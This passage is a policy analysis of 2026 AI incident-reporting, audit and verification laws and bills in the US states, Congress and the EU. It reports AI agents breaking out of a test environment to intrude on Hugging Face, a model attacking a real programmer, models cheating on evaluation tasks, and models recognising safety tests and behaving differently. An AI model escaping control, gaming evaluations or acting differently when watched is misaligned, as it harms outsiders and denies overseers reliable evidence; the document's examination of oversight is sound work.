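A bill in Congress would cover the break-in much more clearly. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026), three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Congress has not passed it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam has separately tried to add model-containment rules to the FRONTIER bill (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

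The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has no fixed compute or revenue threshold. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers to cover, giving particular weight to what a model can do. A covered developer would have seven days to report after it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of the following had occurred:

- a model's attempt to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
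- theft of weights, an attempted theft with a credible chance of success, or a model's own attempt to copy its weights out;
- evidence that a model could seriously help with cyberattacks or with weapons, or could speed up AI research without prompting;
- a near miss.

The Commerce Department could add to the list and would have to demand faster reports where serious harm was imminent or under way.

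The break-in falls under the first item because the agent gained unauthorised access. The bill exempts behaviour that comes solely from a test designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. Breaking into an uninvolved company goes well beyond a test of hacking in a closed environment.

The third item covers abilities, so a developer might have to report before any incident occurs. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had crossed a critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that it had paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI announced this voluntarily, but Moran's bill would have required it to tell the Commerce Department within seven days.

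The near-miss rule applies when an incident of a listed kind was reasonably likely, could have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was avoided only because of something unrelated to the developer's safeguards. The bill's examples of such causes are a third party's conduct, a user's lack of ability or intent to cause harm, and other luck. The volunteer who refused malicious code from an agent in the UK's July test is this kind of third party.

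If a model gave a user most of a workable plan for attacking a water system and the user then lost interest, the developer would have to report the conversation as a near miss. It would not have to report the conversation if its filter had blocked the plan, because the safeguard would have worked.

That distinction keeps routine successes out of the reports, but the word "only" makes the rule narrower than it should be. If the filter misses 40 dangerous answers but blocks the last one, without which the plan is useless, the developer's safeguard has prevented the attack. The bill doesn't count this as a near miss, although officials would want to know how close the attack came to succeeding. The rule also depends on a company admitting that its own protections made no difference, and the company has a reason to credit a safeguard whenever luck also played a part.

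To encourage candour, the bill would bar governments from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, and would bar anyone from using it as evidence against the developer in court. Officials could still use the report to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty itself, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. They could also prove wrongdoing from information they obtained independently. These terms are generous to developers, because if a report showed that a company had repeatedly ignored warnings, officials would need to find the same facts elsewhere before penalising it for this.

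### How wide should the definition be?

A narrow definition like the states' mostly produces reports about events that officials would hear of anyway. Arnold and Llerena also see a circular problem in the deception category. Officials need details from the developer to judge whether an incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe, but the developer has to make that judgment itself before it is required to report the incident.

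The events of 2026 support earlier and wider reporting. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that, after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers looked for similar cases and quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. They could find these cases without a casualty because one company had described what went wrong, so the others knew what to search for.

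Aviation learned from a fatal crash that airlines need to share reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the US set up a confidential system through which pilots report such mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

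*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed something similar for AI two years before these intrusions. Developers would share information about near misses and actual harms with governments, other developers and independent experts. Only developers that contributed information would receive it, so no company could learn from its rivals' failures while hiding its own. Under the state laws, agencies can pass incident reports to other parts of government, but other developers may see only the anonymised yearly totals.

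The case for a narrower definition is mainly about volume. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Models also misbehave in tests all the time. METR, as Arnold and Llerena note, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and some of that cheating would probably count as deceiving evaluators under Moran's bill. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts when it looked for its own intrusions. If just one in a thousand contained an attempt to get around a safeguard, that would mean about 140 reports from a single company's search:

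141,000 × 0.001 = 141.

A small state office could easily miss the one that mattered.

Arnold and Llerena would deal with this by requiring developers to report a wide range of incidents while keeping ordinary reports simple. A developer would send a short notice first and a fuller account after it had contained the problem, or when officials asked for one. It could group less urgent cases in periodic reports, and only a narrower class of serious incidents would carry heavier requirements. Aviation already works roughly like this. Operators must immediately notify investigators of accidents and a fixed list of serious incidents, while the confidential system collects reports of the much larger number of smaller mistakes.

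The comparison with aviation has limits. Thousands of pilots file reports, so removing a pilot's name usually protects them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a reader could often guess which company an anonymous report described. Pilots also know when they have nearly hit something, whereas OpenAI did not connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

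The cybersecurity rule for traded companies gives them four days to report an incident after deciding that it matters to investors, so a company that decides slowly can report late. Illinois's reasonable-belief test is better for this reason, and Moran's bill uses a similar one. If the definition of an incident also included stolen weights and loss of control without injury, such a test would give officials a report while they could still act on it.

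Even a well-designed rule for frontier developers would leave other sources of danger unreported. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents that involve models below the compute threshold.

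## Checking the reports: audits, penalties and the limits of testing

A developer may leave an embarrassing result out of its report. It may also report honestly and still be wrong, for instance because its model recognised a safety test and behaved better than usual. Fines, whistleblowers and auditors can help reduce dishonesty and carelessness, but they do much less to correct misleading tests.

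### False statements and fines

California, New York and Illinois all prohibit materially false or misleading statements. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, California bars all frontier developers from misleading people about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The word "materially" excludes trivial errors, and "misleading" should cover statements that are literally true but give a false impression.

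The California and Illinois bans exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a company that sincerely believed a careless claim could still be liable. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California's legislators added this exception when they amended SB 53 and also cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

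The table combines the state penalties listed in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) with those in Article 101 of the EU AI Act.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |
| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |
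| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Morrison Foerster notes that New York's fines were ten times as high before legislators amended the law. A developer that fails to file its disclosures in the state also owes $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki, or $365,000 for a full year.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, whereas 3% of its revenue would be $600 million. SB 53 also doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company left a misleading framework on its website for a year, a court might treat that as one violation or as several. Being caught misleading the public could cost a company more than the fine, especially if it is trying to sell shares. Only the attorney general can sue under these laws, not competitors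 or members of the public.

The fine in California's SB 53 applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that lied about a catastrophic risk would break the law, but SB 53 sets no penalty for this, so the attorney general would have to rely on another statute.

The EU can fine a developer for intentional or negligent breaches, including giving the Commission false or incomplete answers. That makes it riskier to withhold a bad result that an official has asked about.

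### Employees who report problems

An attorney general can rarely tell that a published document is misleading just by reading it, but the company's employees often can. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection applies only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

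If a covered employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than is usual in civil cases, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the employee who made a report every month on the investigation, and brief directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused.

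Many of the people who know most about a model probably fall outside the definition. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Lau and colleagues report. If he had posted that while still employed, these rules would probably not have protected him, because his job was to train models and the rules do not cover public statements. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report violations. But SB 53 mostly requires reports, so an employee may have a serious concern that involves no violation.

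Internal channels also depend on executives being willing to listen. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. An anonymous channel would have taken such a warning to the same executives, so the right to go to the attorney general matters more than the channel does.

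California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel and monthly updates, though Davis Wright Tremaine presents both as Illinois improvements on California's law. The firm adds that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there depend on general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

### What the EU can demand

Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to check a developer's claims for itself. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it test the model if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and can request access to the model through its ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including access to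 the source code.

What the experts can learn depends on how deep their access goes. Through the ordinary interface, they would meet the same refusals and filters as a customer, so they could measure how well the safeguards work but would learn little about what a thief could do with the weights. SB 53 gives California no comparable right to test a model.

The EU's powers do not yet apply equally to all models, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act.

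### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require an outside audit. Supporters had wanted the same requirement in the California and New York laws, but neither final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

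The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. However, the Illinois General Assembly did not stop developers from choosing their own auditors or hiring the same one every year. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, as critics have long said of financial auditors.

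Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents the developer has published. The developer may require them to read this material on site and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for auditors to compare a document with one they read weeks earlier.

The auditor's report covers:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any material deviations;
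- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- who did the audit, how they did it and what conflicts of interest they had.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. On a plain reading, officials who ask to see the report get it with redactions too. But another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to have some unredacted copies.

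The text of the Act limits this audit to one section, though law firms describe it as an audit of compliance with the Act. That section covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section. An auditor would therefore check whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but wouldn't have to check whether the developer reported incidents to the state on time.

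#### Compliance and adequacy

An audit of this kind can find that a developer kept its promises without judging whether they were good enough. Suppose a framework says that three biologists will spend two days testing each new model for help with weapons. If they do, the developer has complied. The auditor doesn't have to say whether three people could find a serious danger in two days, and the Act calls for recommendations only on how to improve compliance.

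The audit is still useful because the auditor would notice if the biologists had spent one day instead of two, or if managers had ignored a result above the company's threshold. Without an audit, outsiders could learn of either failure only from a whistleblower. But the audit gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, expects audits to involve judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. The Act doesn't clearly require such judgements, but a company's framework can make them necessary. If a company promises that its filters will stop 95% of harmful requests, an auditor can verify the promise only by testing the filters.

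Illinois had a practical reason to start with compliance. An auditor needs a standard to judge whether a framework is adequate, and developers and governments have not agreed on how many experts or how much testing is enough. Two auditors should agree on whether the biologists had spent two days, but they might well disagree on whether two days was enough.

Companies may also be wary of what an auditor writes down. Cooley warns that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, might apply. If developers respond by keeping fewer written records, auditors will have less to examine.

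#### Who is qualified?

Few organisations have both the audit experience and the knowledge of AI safety that Illinois wants. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may know little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from the companies. Firms that already audit cybersecurity could hire AI safety experts before 2028.

In September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Lau and colleagues describe as setting up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. California's SB 53 does not require audits, but the Illinois Act does. A Californian certificate might help an auditor show "demonstrated competence" in Illinois, although the Illinois Act does not mention one. In Congress, the FRONTIER bill would rely on licensed verifiers.

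### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under these rules. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI has filed incident reports in the EU, but neither has led to a public finding that the company broke the law.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the most specific public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity ability. The group argued that the framework then required extra safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI disputed this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for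 models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it did not think this one could do. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case.

The dispute was about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote. If a court accepts any reasonable reading by the company, the company can use its own ambiguous drafting as a defence. An Illinois auditor faced with the same sentence would have to choose a reading and explain it in the report, so the public would at least see the disagreement.

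### When a model suspects a test

An auditor can confirm that a developer ran a test and reported the result accurately. The result may still mislead if the model behaved differently because it detected the test.

That suspicion has become very common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure is a different measure, the share of audit transcripts in which readings of the model's internal activity connected its awareness of a test to a choice it made. That share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

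Even the 43% does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of either the direction or the size of the effect. Both matter a great deal when suspicion is this common. Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times, the model suspects a test in 960 of the runs, and it misbehaves in 10. The headline rate is 1%. But if all 10 cases came from the 40 runs in which it suspected nothing, the rate in those runs was

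10 ÷ 40 = 25%.

The headline rate alone cannot show whether suspicion made a difference. A developer should therefore report the two groups of runs separately, and say so if the second group is too small to support a conclusion. It could also try to suppress the model's internal signal associated with tests and see whether the model behaves differently, but this requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

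Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. In the UK's July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real programmer whom it had wrongly decided was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model thinks the setting is fake. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the model may be behaving well only because of that suspicion.

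Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. Developers could rely more on monitoring models in real use, usually by having a second AI system read an agent's actions and written reasoning. But UK AISI found that several properties that make this monitoring possible are also weakening, so developers cannot simply rely on it where tests fail.

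### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best recent example of what outsiders can add concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its August report, the company told the public that the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

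METR had criticised Anthropic's reporting on this subject before. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the company's February risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned the report's use of a survey and argued that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before AI could do all of the research itself.

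For the later study, a small METR team worked for 11 weeks between August and October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team examined performance data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to help from AI.

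The data on unreleased models were especially important. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that they made it untenable to claim that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. He notes that someone who looked only at public models could still make that claim.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it found that the August report had understated the acceleration of research, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review and its longer study on 5 November, five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

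Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier research.

Readers also have to take a lot on trust. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing. METR had more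 access than these reviewers but had to leave more out, and auditors in Illinois will probably find the same.

No American law required Anthropic to give METR access. Lau and colleagues report that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators embedded access to the company's systems, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Either company could withdraw its commitment.

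A ban on false statements would probably not have corrected the August wording. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so an attorney general would struggle to prove that it was unreasonable. METR could object because it had read the private version, which included the caveat that the true figure might be above two.

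## US federal proposals since 2025 and the conflict with state law

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a frontier developer to report its models' abilities, safeguards or accidents. METR saw Anthropic's private figures only because Anthropic agreed to show them. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would require such reports. Their most persistent disagreement has been about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

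### The order against state laws

Republicans in Congress tried repeatedly in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that in November they were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. Congress did not pass the proposal, and on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

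Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States that kept such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Trump's order has not stopped the three frontier AI laws. New York and Illinois enacted theirs after he signed it, and California's took effect on schedule. No court appears to have suspended any of them, and the commission does not appear to have adopted a reporting standard. The order may have discouraged other states from passing similar laws, but that is hard to measure.

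### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and with OpenAI president Greg Brockman and xAI founder Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps. The companies would set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. The internal auditors appear to be the fourth step.

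None of these steps requires a company to tell the government or the public anything. The auditors report to the company's directors, who could learn of a serious failure and keep it private. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee it, but breaking it carries no fine. The text leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" later.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which had already told developers to disclose incidents immediately, has since pressed them to hire outside safety auditors by a 31 December deadline, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the developers comply, outsiders will know that the auditors exist but may not learn what they find.

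### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft was more than 250 pages long and also covered subjects such as research and job training, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

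The two then introduced H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a 74-page bill that covers only frontier models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July.

The July text divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
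|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Model report at release; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; internal-use summary every three months; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

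The bill counts spending as well as sales, which closes part of the gap in the state laws' revenue test. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years and spent $3 billion on AI would count as large under the bill but not under the state laws. But a developer must exceed both the sales and spending thresholds, so a laboratory that sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

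A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to train, only Congress could extend the law to their developers.

#### Routine reports and the audit

The routine documents closely follow the state template, but federal officials would have more control over them. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and define which changes to a model are big enough to need a new report. Under the state laws, developers decide for themselves which changes are big enough. A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full text.

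The bill restricts false statements less than the state laws do. It prohibits statements in a model report that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. It also penalises false information in a registration, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports that the largest developers file after an outside assessment. Unlike California's ban, it does not cover misleading claims about catastrophic risk made elsewhere, such as in a press release. It also has no whistleblower protections.

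The yearly compliance audit closely resembles Illinois's. Fines could be much larger than under state law, because each day of a violation counts separately. At $1 million a day, a large developer that went a year without publishing a framework could owe $365 million.

#### Incidents without injuries

The bill's biggest improvement on the state laws is in incident reporting. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. They would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

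The bill does not define "loss of control", but the term would probably cover the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents left their test environment without permission. The exemption for tests applies only to the deception category, so it would not cover this incident.

The definition may be too broad, since an employee who opened a file of weights without permission would trigger the same 72-hour deadline as a foreign spy. It may also be too narrow, because the July text does not cover near misses, which the AI Incident Reporting Act would cover.

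#### Verifiers and an unusual standard

For the largest developers, the bill goes beyond checking compliance. A licensed private organisation would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. Each assessment would follow a fixed sequence:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
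2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will correct any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the results to the Under Secretary and publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The verifier would have seven days to report new information that undermined an earlier finding that the safeguards were adequate. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce.

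The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard could permit very large risks. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits, and the verifier sees a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so the model could pass. Forecasts of benefits are also easy to inflate, and the people who would suffer the damage may not be the ones who receive the benefits.

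Developers would choose their own verifiers, as they choose their auditors in Illinois. The bill tries to limit the conflict of interest by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. People harmed by a model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so losing its licence would be a greater threat to the verifier than being sued.

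The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other route.

### A national rule or a national minimum?

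The June draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill had no time limit but covered fewer subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and enforce general laws. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside those three subjects.

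The clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. A state could argue that duties already in force are not new. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

The July text would also have left two gaps. Its ban on state laws had no delayed start date, so it would presumably have taken effect on enactment, a year before the first federal frameworks were due. The part on incidents covered "an AI model" of any size, so a state apparently could not have required a small developer to report stolen weights, even though federal law would not have required it either.

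Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer sells the same model in every state, so one competent national regulator could replace several small offices reading the same reports. Federal officials also have access to classified intelligence about weapons and foreign spies that a state emergency agency may lack. The argument that state rules conflict is weaker, because the three states' laws are so similar. CSIS found that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined share four elements: a safety framework, transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

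Safety groups want a federal minimum that states can exceed. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and many others signed a letter to Senate leaders, urging Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI, 2026). States have been able to pass laws while Congress has not, and a state can respond to a new danger without waiting for a national majority. The drawback is that some future state rules might be badly drafted, and developers would have to follow them all.

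Others doubt that the government should require much. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. At the September signing, Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and the economic growth that AI companies would bring. The Cato Institute listed the June draft's effects on free expression as a subject for closer study. A federal duty to publish opinions about a model's dangers could face the same First Amendment challenge as California's social media law, but a confidential report to a regulator is less exposed to that objection. Voluntary promises are also weak, because the company with the most to hide is the most likely to break them.

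The dispute also affected talks in the Senate. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the day of the White House accord.

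### The bills of November and December

Trahan dropped the attempt to override stronger state laws when she revised the FRONTIER Act. Her office released a summary of the new version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, and would create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs, a Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, also wanted to leave room for states to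 set their own safeguards.

A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed within about two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a third proposal, the MONITOR Act. The table compares these three proposals with the July bill, using Hashim and colleagues' account of the newer texts.

| Proposal | Who checks the developer | What the government could require | Stronger state laws |
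|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Minimum contents for frameworks; emergency suspension | Overridden on three subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | No binding safety standards, but power to block dangerous models | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards; power to block a release | Survive |
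| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approval before each advanced model's release | Survive |

The SAFE AI Act would change reporting the most. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, so officials would not have to rely on a summary that arrived up to three months later. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow and keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals but criticise its timetable, because most measures would not take effect for 18 months. The government would also have to compete with the companies it tests to hire enough skilled evaluators.

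### What companies and advocates propose

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models, and would report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control, and the harm would exceed California's thresholds for casualties or damage. The draft would also override some state laws.

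In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The word "imminent" supports this criticism, since a dangerous ability may exist for months before anyone is about to use it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the company had been advocating the draft's proposals to federal and state lawmakers since June and that Congress should act on them.

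Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after Trump's order on voluntary testing. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53. In early December, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of AI.

ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would give companies much less influence over the process. The government would set binding standards on a fixed cycle and do most of the checking itself. Private verifiers would assist only once their market was strong enough to resist industry influence, and the government would assign them to developers. Assigning them would remove their incentive to please a client, which remains in Anthropic's draft even though payment cannot depend on the result. But ARI's plan needs a well-staffed agency from the start,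 while Anthropic's could begin with existing evaluators.

### The next Congress

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires and must be reintroduced. Democratic committee chairs will decide which bills get hearings, which should help those that preserve state laws. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Supporters will still need Republican votes, and they may have to offer some limits on state laws to get them.

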